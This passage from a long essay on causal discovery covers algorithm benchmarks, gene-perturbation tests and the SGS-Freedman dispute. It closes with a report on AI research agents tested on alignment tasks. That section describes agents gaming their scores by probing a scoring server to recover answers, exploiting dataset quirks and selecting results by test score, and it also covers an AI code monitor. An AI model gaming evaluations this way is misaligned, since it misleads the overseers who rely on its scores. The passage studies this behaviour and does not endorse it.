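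This agreement was found afterwards, since the experiment was over before PC existed. It also leaves most of the original question open, because the greenhouse experiment varied only pH and salinity out of the 14 candidates. Regression and PC gave different results for potassium, copper, magnesium and calcium, and nobody tested those.

### An online course

In the second case, the prediction preceded the experiment. Carnegie Mellon University taught causal reasoning through an online course with voluntary interactive exercises. Students could print the text, but those who studied from the printout could not use the exercises. The researchers recorded 14 variables for each student in 2002, including pre-test scores, the share of modules printed, the share of exercises completed, and quiz and exam results. They gave FCI these data and background knowledge about the order of events. According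 to its graph, discouraging printing and encouraging the exercises should raise final grades.

In 2003 the teachers told students that the exercises seemed to help and that printing the text seemed to get in the way of doing them. They advised students who did print it to make an extra effort to go online. Spirtes and colleagues report that this advice largely succeeded in changing what students did. They ran FCI again on the 2003 data and obtained exactly the graph they expected the intervention to produce.

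This is better evidence than the Spartina case, but it is not yet a test of the main prediction. The published account does not say whether grades rose, how many students took part or whether there was a comparison group. Matching graphs are a weaker check, because a hidden common cause that produced an error in FCI's 2002 graph could produce the same error in 2003. Advice is also a weak intervention, because students choose whether to follow it. If the more diligent students were the ones who followed it, doing the exercises would be correlated with higher grades even if the exercises had no effect, much as taking placebo capsules regularly was correlated with survival in the Coronary Drug Project. The teachers could have separated the two explanations by assigning the advice at random and comparing the groups' grades.

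### Immune cells and yeast

In 2005 Karen Sachs and colleagues published a test of their algorithm on data that came mostly from interventions. They measured 11 signalling molecules in individual human immune cells under nine conditions, most of which involved a chemical that activates or inhibits a particular molecule. The algorithm searched for the graphs that best fitted all nine conditions together and returned 17 arrows. Biologists already regarded 15 of these as well established, and the other two had some support in the literature. The algorithm missed three other established connections. There are 110 possible arrows among 11 molecules, so 17 arrows chosen at random would have included about three of the 18 established ones.

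Most of that agrees with what biologists already believed, but the team also made a new prediction. One of the less familiar arrows implied that a molecule called Erk affects another called Akt, and the graph implied that Erk does not affect a third, PKA. When the researchers reduced the amount of Erk in fresh cells, Akt activity fell and PKA did not change significantly. Although this was a single experiment, it tested two implications of the graph that could have failed, and both held.

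The data became a standard benchmark, in which algorithms are scored against a reference graph drawn from the biological literature. That use is harder to defend, because published versions of the graph differ and it leaves out feedback loops, which are common in cell signalling. Joris Mooij and colleagues warned in 2020 against treating the graph as the truth, partly because some of the changes visible in the data do not fit it. Didelez reports that on these data NOTEARS and another algorithm, CAM, did no better than random graphs, which one can make by shuffling the variables' names on a given graph. Because the reference graph is doubtful, it is hard to know how much of that failure is due to the algorithms.

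In 2010, Marloes Maathuis and colleagues tested predictions against measured effects, so they did not need a reference graph. They had measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 ordinary yeast cultures, and another laboratory had already deleted 234 genes one at a time and recorded what happened to the rest. Their method, IDA, runs PC on the ordinary cultures alone. PC usually returns a class of graphs, so IDA calculates the effect of one gene on another under each graph and keeps the smallest. A pair of genes therefore ranks high only if every graph in the class implies a large effect.

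A prediction counted as correct if the measured effect was among the largest 10 per cent, so a random guess would be right one time in ten. IDA's highest-ranked predictions were correct clearly more often than that, and more often than those of two standard regression methods for large numbers of variables. This is probably the best early evidence that PC can extract useful causal information from observations alone. It supports using the method to decide which experiments to run first, a more modest use than believing a particular arrow in the causal graph.

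### Hundreds of gene perturbations

Laboratories can now reduce the activity of a chosen gene with the gene-editing technology CRISPR and measure the other genes in each cell. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used such data to compare a dozen methods. It covers 622 perturbed genes in K562, a leukaemia cell line, and 383 in RPE1, an epithelial cell line. Each data set has more than 160,000 cells, about 11,000 of them unperturbed. The team held back a fifth of the cells for evaluation.

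Nobody knows the true graph of gene regulation, so Chevalley and colleagues scored the output in two ways. First, they checked how many of the proposed links appear in biological databases. In the table, precision is the share of a method's links that the databases contain, and recall is the share of the databases' links that the method found. GES searches for the graph with the best score by adding and removing arrows, and GIES extends GES to use interventions. DCDI-G is a neural-network method that also uses interventions. GRNBoost, which is not based on causal theory, ranks genes by how well they predict one another. Sortnregress is the deliberately crude algorithm that sorts variables by variance.

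| Method | Uses perturbed cells | Precision, K562 | Recall, K562 | Precision, RPE1 | Recall, RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | no | 26% | 1% | 14% | 1% |
| PC | no | 46% | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| GES | no | 59% | 1% | 38% | 1% |
| GIES | yes | 52% | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| DCDI-G | yes | 44% | 2% | 26% | 3% |
| Sortnregress | no | 63% | 7% | 34% | 9% |
| GRNBoost | no | 22% | 68% | 9% | 87% |

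PC beat random links by 20 percentage points on one cell line and 16 on the other, but sortnregress had higher precision than PC and several times its recall. Access to hundreds of experiments did not help GIES, which had lower precision than GES on both cell lines.

The second score uses the held-back cells to measure, for each proposed arrow, how far perturbing the supposed cause shifted the activity of the supposed effect. DCDI-G had the largest average shift, sortnregress again beat PC on both cell lines, and GIES again did worse than GES. Chevalley and colleagues conclude that methods using interventions do not outperform the others, contrary to results on simulated data.

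The comparison is partly unfair to the algorithms. PC, GES and GIES could not handle hundreds of genes at once, so the team ran them on 30 genes at a time and merged the results. A gene outside the group of 30 can then act as a hidden common cause, which all three methods assume does not exist. Genes also regulate one another in loops, which these methods exclude. The databases favour well-studied genes, and a link missing from them may still be real. The scores are therefore not a conclusive test of the theory. They are still a fair guide to how well the methods work in practice, because a biologist with similar data would face most of the same difficulties.

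### The best results of 2026

The company behind CausalBench then held a public contest, and *The CausalBench Challenge* (Chevalley et al., 2025) reports that the winning entries improved significantly on the earlier baselines. *PSGRN* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, which first labels strongly correlated pairs of genes as probable links. It then trains a classifier to reproduce those labels from the genes' average activity before and after perturbation, and uses the classifier's output to correct the labels and rank the pairs again.

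On K562, 99.5 per cent of PSGRN's top 1,000 links had a statistically significant effect in the held-back cells, compared with 88.5 per cent for MixScale, the strongest established rival. But the held-back cells had undergone the same perturbations as the training cells, so a program could succeed by listing the genes that had responded in training. MeanDifference, another contest entry, does little more than that, and it slightly outperformed PSGRN on K562. Listing the 1,000 most correlated pairs achieved about 90 per cent of PSGRN's score on K562 and 86 per cent on RPE1, while DCDI-G reached about a third or less in the same comparison. The PSGRN team also compared settings of their program by their scores on the test cells, which tends to inflate the chosen setting's score.

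Song and colleagues ran a harder test by withholding all the data on some perturbations, so that MeanDifference had nothing to copy. The links PSGRN proposed for the unseen genes had effects more than twice as large, on average, as those GRNBoost proposed. When they trained PSGRN only on unperturbed cells, which is the task PC was designed for, 69.5 per cent of its top 1,000 links on K562 and 37.7 per cent on RPE1 had significant effects. PSGRN was then predicting the effects of interventions from observations alone, although it relies on correlation and a classifier and has no proof of correctness.

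*Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* (Lorch, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original aim of finding direct causes. It models a cell as a system of equations that settles into a steady state, and a perturbation as a push that moves the system to a new one. The total change in each gene mixes direct effects with effects that pass through other genes. The method estimates the direct effects separately by comparing the initial push with the final change across many perturbations.

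They applied it to 1,000 genes in K562 cells and checked the 50 strongest direct effects. In 33 of the 50 cases (66 per cent), perturbing the supposed cause significantly changed the supposed effect, compared with 13.8 per cent of all gene pairs. But the data used to fit the model already included those perturbations, and simply choosing the pairs with the largest measured changes would have given a rate close to 100 per cent. A significant change also doesn't show that the effect is direct, since it could have passed through a third gene. The other 17 pairs didn't show the significant change that a strong direct effect should produce.

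A second test answers the first of these objections. Lorch and colleagues divided the 41 genes that appeared as causes into five groups and retrained the model five times, leaving out the perturbations of a different group each time. The 25 strongest links predicted for the withheld genes were 2.71 times as likely as usual to show an effect. The model also predicted the effects of perturbing two genes together, for pairs it had not seen, and was more accurate overall than the established methods. But a simple rule that adds the two genes' separate effects did just as well for some kinds of pair, such as those in which one gene's effect dominates.

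"Virtual cell" models are neural networks meant to replace some laboratory experiments. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang cite a 2025 finding that these models predict the responses of individual genes no better than simple linear baselines. They also fed the predictions of four such models to causal discovery algorithms, and argue that the models exaggerate the effects of perturbations, which makes the causal network among genes harder to recover.

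### Machines with known physics

Cells are noisy and incompletely understood, which could explain the poor results. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, largely avoided both problems by building two computer-controlled devices whose physics is well known. One is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and light sensors, in which a computer can set 32 of the 41 numerical and categorical variables. The other is a wind tunnel with two fans and several barometers, in which the computer can set 21 of 32 variables. The researchers drew up a causal graph for each device from physical knowledge and checked it with randomised experiments.

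The experiments used one algorithm for each of three kinds of data. GES, which used observations of the light tunnel, and UT-IGSP, which also used interventions, both found the strong linear effects of the light source on the sensors. Both did poorly on the polarisers, whose effect is nonlinear, and on some small additional lights, whose effects are weak. PCMCI+, an algorithm for measurements over time, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel, although it was designed for that kind of data. These illustrations used only one method per task, so they don't rank the algorithms, but they do show failures on a system far simpler than a cell.

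The devices also allow a direct comparison of real and simulated data. When Gamella and colleagues simulated the law relating the polarisers' angle to the light that passes through, a program for discovering formulas found the right one every time. On real measurements from the light tunnel, its answer depended on the random numbers it started from. The wind tunnel can also adjust its own fans to hold the air pressure constant. This is a physical version of the thermostat problem, and researchers could use it to test how algorithms perform when a mechanism maintains a cancellation.

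In the graphs for these devices, an arrow means that experiments or physical knowledge support an effect. The graphs are still incomplete, because a missing arrow may only mean that the experiments were too small to detect an effect.

### Why experiments also need assumptions

Larger experiments would not entirely solve that problem. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, shows that experiments identify a causal graph only under assumptions about it. Experiments that each change one variable are enough if there are no hidden common causes or loops and the Markov and faithfulness assumptions hold, but they may not be enough if hidden common causes are possible.

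Eberhardt's example has three measured variables, X, Y and Z. X affects Y, and Y affects Z. One hidden variable affects both X and Z, and another affects both Y and Z. The question is whether X also affects Z directly.

- Setting X changes Z in either case, because the effect passes through Y. Conditioning on Y does not help, since Y is a common effect of X and the second hidden variable, and conditioning on it links X to Z through that variable.
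- Setting Y blocks the route through Y, but X and Z remain correlated because of the first hidden variable.
- Setting Z breaks every arrow into Z, including the one in question.

An experimenter who sets both X and Y can usually find the answer, because Z then depends on X only if a direct arrow runs from X to Z. With n measured variables and possible hidden causes, the worst case requires n different experiments, including one that sets all the variables but one. For the 622 genes in K562, setting every pair would take 193,131 experiments, and in the worst case one experiment would have to set 621 genes at once.

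Assuming that all effects are linear can replace many of these experiments. Suppose raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.5, and raising Y by one unit raises Z by 0.4. Raising X by one unit then raises Z by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through Y. If an experiment on X finds that Z rises by 0.3 in total, the direct effect of X on Z must be 0.1. Linearity is enough for this calculation even with hidden common causes, loops and violations of faithfulness.

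Without such an assumption, even an experiment that sets both X and Y can miss a direct effect of X on Z. In Eberhardt's last example, every variable is either 0 or 1, and the two hidden variables have four equally likely combinations. With Y set to 1 and X set to 0, the probability that Z is 1 is 0.8 in all four combinations. With both set to 1, it is 0.825, 0.775, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the combination. These also average 0.8, so no experiment on the three measured variables can reveal the direct effect, even though it is present in every combination.

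Eberhardt concludes that experiments cannot be a gold standard on their own, which is right for claims that one variable directly causes another. Claims about total effects are easier to test. If an experimenter sets X at random and Z changes by more than chance would explain, then X affects Z, directly or indirectly, even if there are hidden variables. Maathuis and colleagues could therefore score predicted effects without knowing the causal graph, whereas the 66 per cent reported by Lorch and colleagues is only indirect evidence about direct causes.

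### What many interventions can reveal

One successful prediction may be luck, and readers usually cannot tell how many unsuccessful ones went unpublished. In K562 cells, 13.8 per cent of gene pairs show an effect. If ten teams each tested one link chosen at random, the chance that at least one would have a success to report is 1 − 0.862¹⁰, or about 77 per cent. The chance that 33 or more of 50 random links would succeed is negligible. A large test also shows how many predictions failed, so it gives an error rate, which the Spartina and online course cases could not.

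With enough interventions, researchers can also test whether success on simulated data carries over to real experiments. In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) tested six methods on real data and five of them on simulated data as well. On simulated networks of ten genes, a pretrained neural network called AVICI scored 0.92, DCDI 0.90 and MeanDifference 0.80, on a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. On real melanoma cells with 221 perturbed genes, MeanDifference came first instead, and many of the other methods scored close to the random baseline.

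That comparison partly tests whether genes respond to perturbation, which favours MeanDifference because it measures this directly. But MeanDifference also came first in a separate test, on 40 of the genes, of whether the proposed links join genes that biologists already group together. It scored 0.27, against 0.13 for random links, so even the best method did poorly.

Sprengel and Velten compared the graphs that different methods produced for all 221 genes. No two shared more than 4.8 per cent of their combined links, so at most one of the graphs can be mostly right. A researcher who had run only one of the methods would not have seen this disagreement.

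## How the dispute was argued and how far it was settled

Most of these experimental comparisons appeared after SGS and their critics had stopped answering each other in print. The main exchange ran from 1993 to 1999. In October 1993, the year the SGS book was published, both sides attended the "Causality in Crisis" conference at the University of Notre Dame. Glymour presented the theory, and Freedman presented the critique that he published in 1997. In *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, Scheines recalls that many people there found the theory hard to understand or assess, which is why he wrote this less formal account.

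The dispute then moved to the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, where Humphreys and Freedman reviewed the book in 1996 under the title *The Grand Leap*. The journal printed two replies in 1997, *In search of the philosopher's stone* by Korb and Wallace of Monash University and another by Spirtes and colleagues. Freedman and Humphreys responded in *Synthese* with *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?* (1999), writing that the replies "leave our position unchanged". They still thought it premature at best to claim a rigorous method of inferring causation from association, and they still read the book's examples as signs of failure. The same volume contained Glymour's answer to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who had been criticising the group's work since 1989.

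After six years neither side had conceded the main point. One reason is that they were often judging different claims.

### Three claims in one book

The critics attacked the claim that SGS had built a general method for finding causes. *The Grand Leap* says SGS's book promises a "quick, virtually automated" way to turn association into causation, with no need to know the subject. Freedman could support this reading with a passage from the book. In it, SGS wrote that the "straightforward solution" to finding which variables influence an outcome was to run PC, FCI or another reliable algorithm and apply their theorems. "No extra theory is required," they added. But the passage begins by assuming that the investigator has measured the right variables.

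In the preface, Spirtes and colleagues make a more cautious, conditional claim: "Where the axioms are accepted, so must the theorems be." They add that the theorems alone give no information about how reliable the methods are in the short run. Doubts about the axioms do not refute this claim, but defending the theorems does not show that the engine works. Because the book contains both this claim and the bolder one, each side could quote it accurately and miss the other's point.

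The third claim was that the methods were better than existing practice. Glymour's evidence included a large simulation study of the group's 1987 program, which revised models containing unmeasured causes. The popular programs of the time, which added one connection at a time and kept only the best result at each step, found the correct model in 11 to 13 per cent of trials. The 1987 program returned a set of models that included the correct one more than 90 per cent of the time. Picking a model at random from that set would have given the correct one in more than 40 per cent of trials.

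That is a large improvement, at least on simulated data, but it could not persuade Freedman, because he already agreed with SGS that the usual methods were unreliable for finding causes. He wanted social scientists to work on measurement, study design and theory, and did not expect better statistical methods to help much.

### Cartwright's objections and Glymour's answer

Cartwright's first criticisms concerned the 1987 program, which relied on an early form of the faithfulness assumption. One of her examples came from an experiment in Texas and Georgia that gave monthly payments to randomly chosen, newly released prisoners. A year later, those who had received payments had been rearrested at the same rate as those who had not. The project's leaders nevertheless concluded that the payments reduced crime. They reasoned that the payments increased crime by discouraging work, so they must also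 have reduced it by the same amount in some other way. The sociologist Hans Zeisel resigned from the committee overseeing the experiment in protest.

Glymour's group also rejected the leaders' conclusion, because it required two effects to cancel exactly. Cartwright objected that nobody could tell whether unemployment causes crime without empirical evidence.

Glymour (1999), in *Rabbit Hunting*, replied in terms of prior probabilities. He argued that someone who gives no weight to exact cancellation should conclude that the payments probably had no effect, while someone who expects cancellation could hardly ever conclude from an experiment that a treatment does nothing, because the groups in a social experiment nearly always differ in some way besides the treatment. This answers general scepticism well, but Cartwright had also asked, more modestly, for evidence about one particular link.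 Glymour and Cartwright disagreed about the prior, and Robins and Wasserman showed in the same year how much such conclusions can depend on it.

Cartwright's best-known objection to the causal Markov assumption involves an imaginary chemical factory. Each day the factory runs its process, there is an 80 per cent chance that the process works and produces both a useful chemical and a pollutant. If it fails, it produces neither. The Markov assumption requires two effects of a common cause to be independent once the cause is known. On a day when the process runs, the chance of getting both the chemical and the pollutant should therefore be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, but it is 0.8.

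Glymour answered that no such factory exists. SGS had defended the assumption as a claim about the actual world. They had argued that almost all experience with systems that people can test repeatedly supports it, and had challenged critics to produce a real exception. Glymour thought apparent exceptions usually come from incomplete descriptions. In this case, recording whether the process worked each day would restore the independence.

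The factory example shows that the assumption is not true by definition, but Glymour did not rely on its being so. Users of PC, however, normally work with incomplete descriptions. If an investigator has recorded only which factory supplied the chemical, PC will wrongly connect the chemical to the pollutant, even if the assumption holds for a fuller list of variables.

Cartwright recommended testing hypotheses in ways suited to individual circumstances. Glymour replied that this did not provide a way to find hypotheses, and that "guessing is not a method". He also pointed out that using his group's program takes a good deal of adaptation, since users have to transform variables, remove trends from their data and decide which arrows to forbid or require. This fairly describes careful work, but work that depends on such choices is far from needing "no extra theory".

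He then listed five successes, including the Spartina grass and the armed forces test. In the third, Druzdzel and Glymour used survey data on American universities to predict in 1993 that admitting students with higher test scores would reduce the dropout rate. Carnegie Mellon changed its scholarship formula, and scores then rose every year while the dropout rate fell. Glymour gives no comparison with other universities, so something else may have caused the fall. In the fourth, Swedish physicists used the program to work out which readings from a miscalibrated satellite instrument they could trust. After they recalibrated their software, the discrepancies with theory were half as large.

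The fifth case, on identifying minerals from the light they reflect, is the strongest. A simplified version of PC analysed 191 rock samples of known composition and did about as well as a human expert on all but one class of minerals. The expert took about 12 hours and could consult reference works. With so many known answers, the test could measure how often the program was wrong. But everyone already knew that a rock's minerals determine the light it reflects, so the program only had to pick the relevant causes from a list.

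### Smoking and lung cancer

The two camps' standards of evidence differed most clearly over smoking. Studies in the 1950s found that smokers were much more likely than non-smokers to get lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested the constitutional hypothesis, that genes might dispose people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued against it in 1959, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General's report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer.

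SGS reviewed this controversy in their book, and Glymour's *An Outline of the History of Methods of Discovering Causality* reprints the review. The Surgeon General had proposed five criteria for causation: the association should be consistent across studies, strong, specific to the disease, correctly ordered in time, and coherent, meaning that no other explanation would fit. SGS called these criteria "an intellectual disgrace" and argued that no precise version of them would reliably distinguish a cause from a common cause.

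Cornfield and colleagues had a better argument. Suppose smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, but smoking has no effect. A single gene could explain this only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If one non-smoker in ten carried it, at least nine smokers in ten would have to carry it. SGS objected, with some justification, that there might be several common causes. If the disease required two independent factors, each would need to be only three times as common among smokers.

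But the constitutional hypothesis had to explain much more than one ratio. As SGS pointed out, cigarette smokers would have to differ genetically from pipe smokers, heavy smokers from light ones, and people who quit from people who did not. The epidemiologists dismissed this as too implausible to take seriously, and SGS complained that they had done so without disproving it.

Freedman granted that the epidemiologists' arguments were imperfect but found the evidence as a whole compelling, and far stronger than anything he had seen in the social sciences. The evidence came from death certificates, autopsies, twin studies, animal experiments and comparisons of people who smoked different amounts. Because these sources had different weaknesses, a single rival explanation could not easily account for all the results.

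The two sides read similar evidence from twin studies differently. If genes explain the association, as the constitutional hypothesis holds, it should disappear among identical twins with different smoking habits. The Surgeon General had cited a Scandinavian twin study as strong evidence against the hypothesis. SGS pointed out that only four of the identical twins in it had died of lung cancer, two of them heavy smokers and two non-smokers. Freedman cited later twin registries and conceded that the lung cancer numbers were still small, but he thought the data on heart disease and total mortality made the hypothesis untenable anyway.

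Freedman also noticed that SGS had never run their algorithms on the smoking data, which he called "a remarkable omission". They had argued the case in ordinary English, a method he approved of. The reason may have been practical, since PC needs a single table with a value of every variable for every person, whereas the smoking studies had measured different variables and some of the subjects were mice or dogs. Even with such a table, PC could not have ruled out an unmeasured gene.

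One of Freedman's arguments depended on a misleading quotation. He quoted SGS, with marked omissions, as writing that effects "cannot be predicted from" sample conditional probabilities. He argued that if this applied generally, they had given up the claim to infer causation from association. He invited readers to check the original, where the sentence describes what follows if common causes confound smoking and cancer, a condition his omissions had removed. A stronger objection would have been that investigators seldom know whether that condition holds.

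Randomised experiments did not settle the question either. In a ten-year trial that Rose and colleagues reported in 1982, middle-aged men encouraged to stop smoking did not have a significantly lower rate of lung cancer than the comparison group, and their overall mortality was higher. In a larger trial, the group that received help had more lung cancer deaths. The numbers were small in both trials, and SGS suggested that the men who cut down may have been those whose lungs were already in poor health.

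The epidemiologists were right that smoking causes lung cancer. SGS agreed, though they disparaged the informal methods behind the conclusion. The epidemiologists' success counts in favour of Freedman's standard, but one success does not show how often informal judgement is wrong. An overall safety assessment of an AI system will need judgement of this kind, because it has to combine many pieces of research that are inconclusive on their own.

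### What was settled, and how

Proof settled the questions that both sides could state in the same terms. The critics did not dispute that PC finds the correct equivalence class from unlimited data if its assumptions hold. The defenders gave up hope of a sample size large enough for every case, and by 1999 Glymour was writing that the algorithms' convergence "is not uniform". In the same year, Freedman and Humphreys wrote that the theorems have no implications for samples of any realistic size. They were right about the 1993 guarantee, although researchers have since derived stronger guarantees from stronger or different assumptions.

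Data settled some narrower questions, usually without anyone announcing it. In 1999 Glymour wrote that regression excluded two of the seven subtests of the armed forces test, which agreed with Freedman's finding and contradicted the 1993 book. The complaint that the methods have no successes is also out of date because of IDA's predictions about yeast genes, but the later comparisons on human cells do not support the claim that the methods are a general engine.

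Cases were not always retold accurately. Glymour wrote in 1999 that salinity had no effect on the Spartina grass when pH was held constant, but the group's later survey, by Spirtes and colleagues, reports an effect at pH 6.

SGS made other objections moot by narrowing their claims, as they did in the case of foreign investment and dictatorship. Glymour also came to present the program's failure to reach a conclusion as useful "negative information". His example was the data behind *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence and social class in the United States. The program reports that an unlimited number of causal models would fit those data. Freedman had little reason to object to a program that discourages people from drawing causal conclusions. But SGS did not label the narrower claims as retractions, so readers of only the 1993 book cannot tell which of its claims they still defend.

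Researchers have not settled how often the assumptions fail, or nearly fail, in the systems people study, or what users should require of a method in the meantime. Glymour's *The Theory of Search Is the Economics of Discovery* lists questions to ask about any search method, and the table applies them to PC.

| Question | Answer for PC |
|---|---|
| What is the method searching for, and what counts as getting it right? | The equivalence class of the true graph |
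| How much does each kind of error matter? | It depends on the user, who can trade missed connections against false ones by changing the significance level |
| Does the method reach the right answer with unlimited data, and in what sense? | Yes, under its assumptions, but only pointwise |
| How does it behave on finite samples? | In simulations, well on sparse graphs and poorly on dense ones |
| Why search only these hypotheses? | Excluding loops and hidden common causes makes the search simpler and its answers more informative |
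| How wrong can it be if the true hypothesis is not among them? | It can reverse the direction of causation, and there is no general limit on the error |

Freedman had been pressing the last of these questions since 1993. Glymour drew up the list while commenting on a search method by the econometrician David Hendry, and he admitted that he could not answer many of the questions from reading Hendry's essay. He also wanted simulations to "explore the bounds of failure, not just easy cases". Glymour himself defended automated search, and critics had asked much the same about his own method.

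These questions concern a method's general reliability, but a user also needs to know whether a particular output is wrong. Didelez quotes the causal discovery researcher Dominik Janzing, who said in a 2024 keynote that the results are often wrong and that "we rarely know whether they are wrong". Janzing added that researchers rarely even understand what "wrong" means. Suppose one kind of cholesterol causes heart disease and another prevents it. Two diets could lower total cholesterol by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. An arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease would then be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

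Asking experts only partly solves the problem. An arrow from A to Z in the graph means that A causes Z directly, rather than through other variables in the graph. In Didelez's experience, experts may know that A causes Z without knowing whether it does so directly. Didelez also warns of confirmation bias when experts draw the graph themselves.

### Wide use without agreement

In their survey, written around 2010, Spirtes and colleagues said that hostilities from most statisticians and philosophers had only partly ceased, but they also described causal search as "almost routine" in fields such as brain imaging. A field can adopt a method without resolving the objections to it, especially if the critics work in other fields.

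Glymour's *An Outline of the History of Methods of Discovering Causality* describes how causal search developed largely in computer science, while professional statisticians adopted Donald Rubin's potential outcomes framework, which compares what would happen to the same person under different treatments. That framework usually takes the order of causes as known, so its users have less need for a program to find it. Glymour thinks this helped harden statisticians' dislike of causal search.

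The new algorithms may also be used less than their number suggests. Glymour calls applications by people who did not develop the methods "less impressive" than the technical progress, though he allows that researchers may use a search program without reporting it. Didelez has seen little practical use, for example in epidemiology, of the proposals for building a graph from expert knowledge and data combined.

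A method's critics could be right even if everyone used the method. Social scientists kept using regression to discover causes despite warnings from SGS and Freedman. SGS found it odd that the statistics profession thrived on people using its methods in ways it told its audience were unwarranted. Freedman listed "We are only doing what everybody else does" among modellers' stock replies.

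## AI research agents tested on alignment tasks with a score

Researchers can test AI agents on tasks with a numerical score, which most users of causal discovery never had. The two Anthropic projects in which agents outscored people, published in April and August 2026, both used such tasks. To judge the methods the agents found, readers also need to know how the agents got their scores and what happened when people tried the methods elsewhere.

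### Learning from a weaker teacher

In the April project, Wen and colleagues used a weak language model instead of a human supervisor to label training examples for a stronger model. The weak model was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the stronger one was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

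A student that copies its teacher's labels faithfully also copies the mistakes. But a larger model has learned more from its initial training, so a good method might let it overtake its teacher. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak baseline) ÷ (ceiling − weak baseline).

The weak baseline is the teacher's own performance, and the ceiling is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that reaches 64.6 per cent has a PGR of 4.6 ÷ 20 = 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4 per cent has a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. Dividing by a small gap magnifies noise. An error of one percentage point changes the PGR by 0.05 if the gap is 20 points, but by 0.2 if the gap is 5.

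Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000. The two researchers could have worked at most 336 hours in seven days, even without sleeping, and they were adapting known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The result therefore shows that a large amount of searching has become cheap, but not that an agent is a better researcher than a person hour for hour.

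The agents still benefited from a little human direction. Each began with a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best score was almost three times the human score rather than four times.

### How the agents gamed the score

Agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In a maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In a coding task, the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, but agents ran the programs against tests instead. They also grouped the programs by the AI model that had probably written them, since some groups contained more correct programs than others.

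The agents also exploited the scoring server, which returned a PGR for every set of predictions. An agent could submit its predictions, change one answer and submit again. If the score rose, the new answer was right. Repeating this for every question would have revealed the whole answer key, but the agents did it only for the five answers they were least sure of. They also trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score highest and used it to train the next model.

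None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified gamed entries, but the team could disqualify only the gaming it noticed. Even an agent that didn't game the task chose between methods by their scores on the test data, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method would do on new examples.

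In maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also passed a standard check. Wen and colleagues had taken some of their test questions from different sources than the training questions, since a method that exploits a quirk of one data set should fail on another. NOTEARS had similarly benefited from simulated data sets that all shared the same pattern of variances. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new data sets, as they did with two of their own.

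### From the chat task to a production model

The researchers took two methods that the agents had found on the chat task and applied them to maths and coding, changing only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding, because it relied on guesses the student made before any further training, and those were much poorer for code.

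They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a publicly available Anthropic model. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. The Decoder emphasised this failure in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and wrote in the headline that the results "vanished in production".

That slightly overstates the evidence, because the 0.97 method may never have been tested in production. Anthropic describes the method tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical report as one with a PGR of 0.78. This method asks the strong model, in several wordings, which of two replies it prefers. It uses the answers to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong, then trains the student on corrected labels. On Anthropic's data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues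 suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely, since they did not let the model reason before choosing, but they had not tested this explanation. A single trial of one method is little evidence about the agents' other ideas, but it shows that a large gain on small models can disappear on a production model.

### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, Chen and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce. Three to five benchmarks counted towards the score for each failure. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

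share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score).

This is the PGR formula with a perfect score as the ceiling. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them and takes a root. If a method closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63 per cent but the geometric mean is 43 per cent. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero, so an agent cannot score well by neglecting one of them.

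The design blocked several of the April tricks. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they could not extract labels by changing answers one at a time. They never saw the test questions, and the rules forbade them to train on answers written by Claude or any larger model. A separate AI monitor read each method's code before training, which took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The team also kept one benchmark for each failure secret from the agents.

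| Failure | Gap closed on scored benchmarks | What the held-out benchmark tested | Size of the larger model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Rewards against ethics in text adventures | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Tasks that involve using tools | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks (tricks for obtaining harmful help) | 67% | An unseen family of tricks | 1.8 times |
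| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation, from a scored benchmark | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games, from a scored benchmark | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2 times |
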